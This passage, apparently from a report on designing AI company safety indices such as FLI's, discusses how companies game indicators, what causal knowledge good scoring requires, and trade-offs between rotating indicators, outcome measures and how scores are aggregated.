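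3. Ask the method for a scoring rule that makes testing more thorough.
4. If it finds one, longer reports must cause better testing, because companies could change nothing else. If it reports that there is none, better testing causes longer reports.

Each use of the method reveals the direction of one link, so a person who knows which variables are linked can find every direction by repeating the steps. In general, these directions can't be found from past data alone. A method that reliably designs good incentives must therefore contain causal knowledge from another source, even if its designers don't describe it as causal.

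The proof assumes that every cause can be changed in some way that raises its effect on average. Miller and colleagues give a case where this fails. Suppose a safety practice helps half of all companies and harms the other half by the same amount. The practice affects every company's safety, but no scoring rule can raise average safety by changing how much companies use it.

The theorem rules out a dependable shortcut to good measures, such as scoring whatever careful companies happened to have in common last year. Good measures are still possible. Miller and colleagues write that their results are "not hardness results per se", because people discover causes all the time, often by experiment. An index maker may also choose a good indicator by luck.

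Scoring only what is hard to fake doesn't avoid the problem either. Some researchers assume that a change takes no effort unless it advances the goal, and that larger improvements take more effort. Miller and colleagues show that estimating this effort from data requires the same causal knowledge, because one must first know which changes are real improvements.

For each indicator, index makers should be able to list the steps by which a higher score would make a company safer, and the evidence for each step. For a whistleblowing policy, the steps are that staff read it, feel safer and report more faults, and that managers fix those faults. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has good evidence about the text of the policies and almost none about the later steps.

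FLI could also run small experiments. It might choose four of its nine companies at random and tell only those four that it will grade how quickly they repair faults that staff report. If this had no effect, the chance that those four would show the four largest improvements in repair speed would be 1 in 126. FLI would need access to repair times at all nine companies, and the companies would have to agree not to discuss the grading with one another.

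### What companies' responses can teach

Companies already run a kind of experiment whenever they respond to an index. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021) argue that raters can learn from these responses which features matter. In their example, a university finds that applicants' school grades and the make of car their parents arrive in both predict success. If it rewards grades, pupils study more and do better at university. If it rewards cars, families rent expensive ones, cars stop predicting success, and the university corrects its formula.

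Bechavod and colleagues model a scorer who publishes a weight for each feature. People arrive one at a time, and each spends a limited budget on the feature that raises their score most per unit spent. The scorer sees each person's true outcome and periodically recalculates the weights from all the data, using ordinary least-squares regression. The researchers prove that the weights approach the true ones for every feature that enough people have changed. With a suitable rule for choosing between weights that fit the data equally well, people eventually change every feature.

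To see why this works, suppose safety depends only on testing, but companies that test more have always written longer reports, so the measures of testing and report length have always had the same value.

| | Testing | Report length | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, before | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Company B, before | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Company A, after the index rewards long reports | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Company B, after the index rewards long reports | 3 | 4 | 3 |

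Let a be the weight on testing and b the weight on report length. Before the companies respond to the index, companies A and B both give the same equation, a + b = 1, so the true weights could be 1 and 0, or 0 and 1. Afterwards, company A also gives a + 2b = 1. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives b = 0, so a = 1, which means the companies' gaming has revealed that report length is a useless indicator.

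This is consistent with the theorem, because the companies' responses supply the missing experiment. But the rater has to observe the goal eventually, and that is the hardest condition to meet for AI companies. A university learns within a few years who graduates, whereas nobody can yet observe whether a company would have prevented a catastrophe. Raters would therefore have to use partial outcomes, such as the number of serious incidents or resistance to new attacks.

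The changes must also be real. Bechavod and colleagues distinguish pupils who study for an exam from pupils who cheat, and note that cheating teaches the scorer nothing. If companies falsely reported more testing, safety would stay the same, and a rater who believed them might even wrongly conclude that testing doesn't matter.

Raters need many responses too. FLI has given 30 overall scores across the four editions of its index, which covered six to nine companies each time, and the current edition has 37 indicators. A regression can't estimate 37 separate weights from 30 observations. Companies also tend to change many things together before a deadline, and if two features always change together, no amount of data can show which one mattered. Raters scoring nine companies can therefore learn from strategic responses about only a few indicators at a time, and only where somebody can observe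 results.

### Choices for whoever builds an index

Stable indicators like FLI's make editions easier to compare and let companies see what they need to do. This is useful if the indicators lead to improvement, but a company can also prepare the evidence for them instead of improving safety.

An index could replace some indicators in every edition or keep them secret until it has graded the companies. Suppose 30 of 37 indicators stay fixed and the rater draws the other seven from a pool of 70. If a company fakes one item in the pool, that item has a 10% chance of counting, whereas real improvement helps whichever items are drawn. A much better result on the fixed indicators than on the changing ones would be a warning sign of gaming. But readers could compare only the 30 fixed indicators across editions, and secret indicators can't guide a company that wants to improve. Companies would also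 need a chance to correct mistakes after the grading.

FLI's index has some of the disadvantages of both approaches, because companies can predict most of it, and changes in the panel and in a few indicators make editions hard to compare. FLI could make editions easier to compare by asking each new panel to regrade a few old files. For example, if the July 2026 panel had regraded Meta's December file at 1.00 instead of the original 1.10, Meta's gain on a consistent standard would have been 0.32 points instead of 0.22.

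Index makers also have to choose between scoring companies' practices and scoring outcomes. Companies can quickly change their procedures, or only the descriptions of them, while serious incidents are so rare that one year's record is weak evidence. Suppose a careless company has a serious incident once in five years on average and a careful one once in ten. The chance of a year without one is 82% for the careless company and 90% for the careful one. Such a year therefore raises the probability that a company is careful from 50% to only about 52%. Results that appear more often, such as how long a company takes to repair a reported fault, are a reasonable compromise, though measuring them usually requires inside access.

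A single measure is easy to understand, but companies put all their effort into it. Using many measures spreads the effort, but averaging them lets a company offset a serious weakness with easy points elsewhere. Meta received an F for Existential Safety in both of the latest editions, and its overall score still rose. If the index used each company's lowest domain grade, Meta would have scored zero both times and could have raised its score only by improving its weakest area. But one mistaken grade could then decide a company's whole score, so it is better to print the lowest grade beside the average than to replace the average with it.

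If FLI published its weights, readers could check how it reached a score, but companies could also see which points are easiest to earn. FLI's reviewers choose their own weights. They used that freedom well when they gave little credit for signatures, but it also makes scores depend on who sits on the panel. FLI could keep this discretion and publish the reviewers' grades without their names, so that readers could see how much the reviewers disagree while companies still wouldn't know how much each indicator counts.
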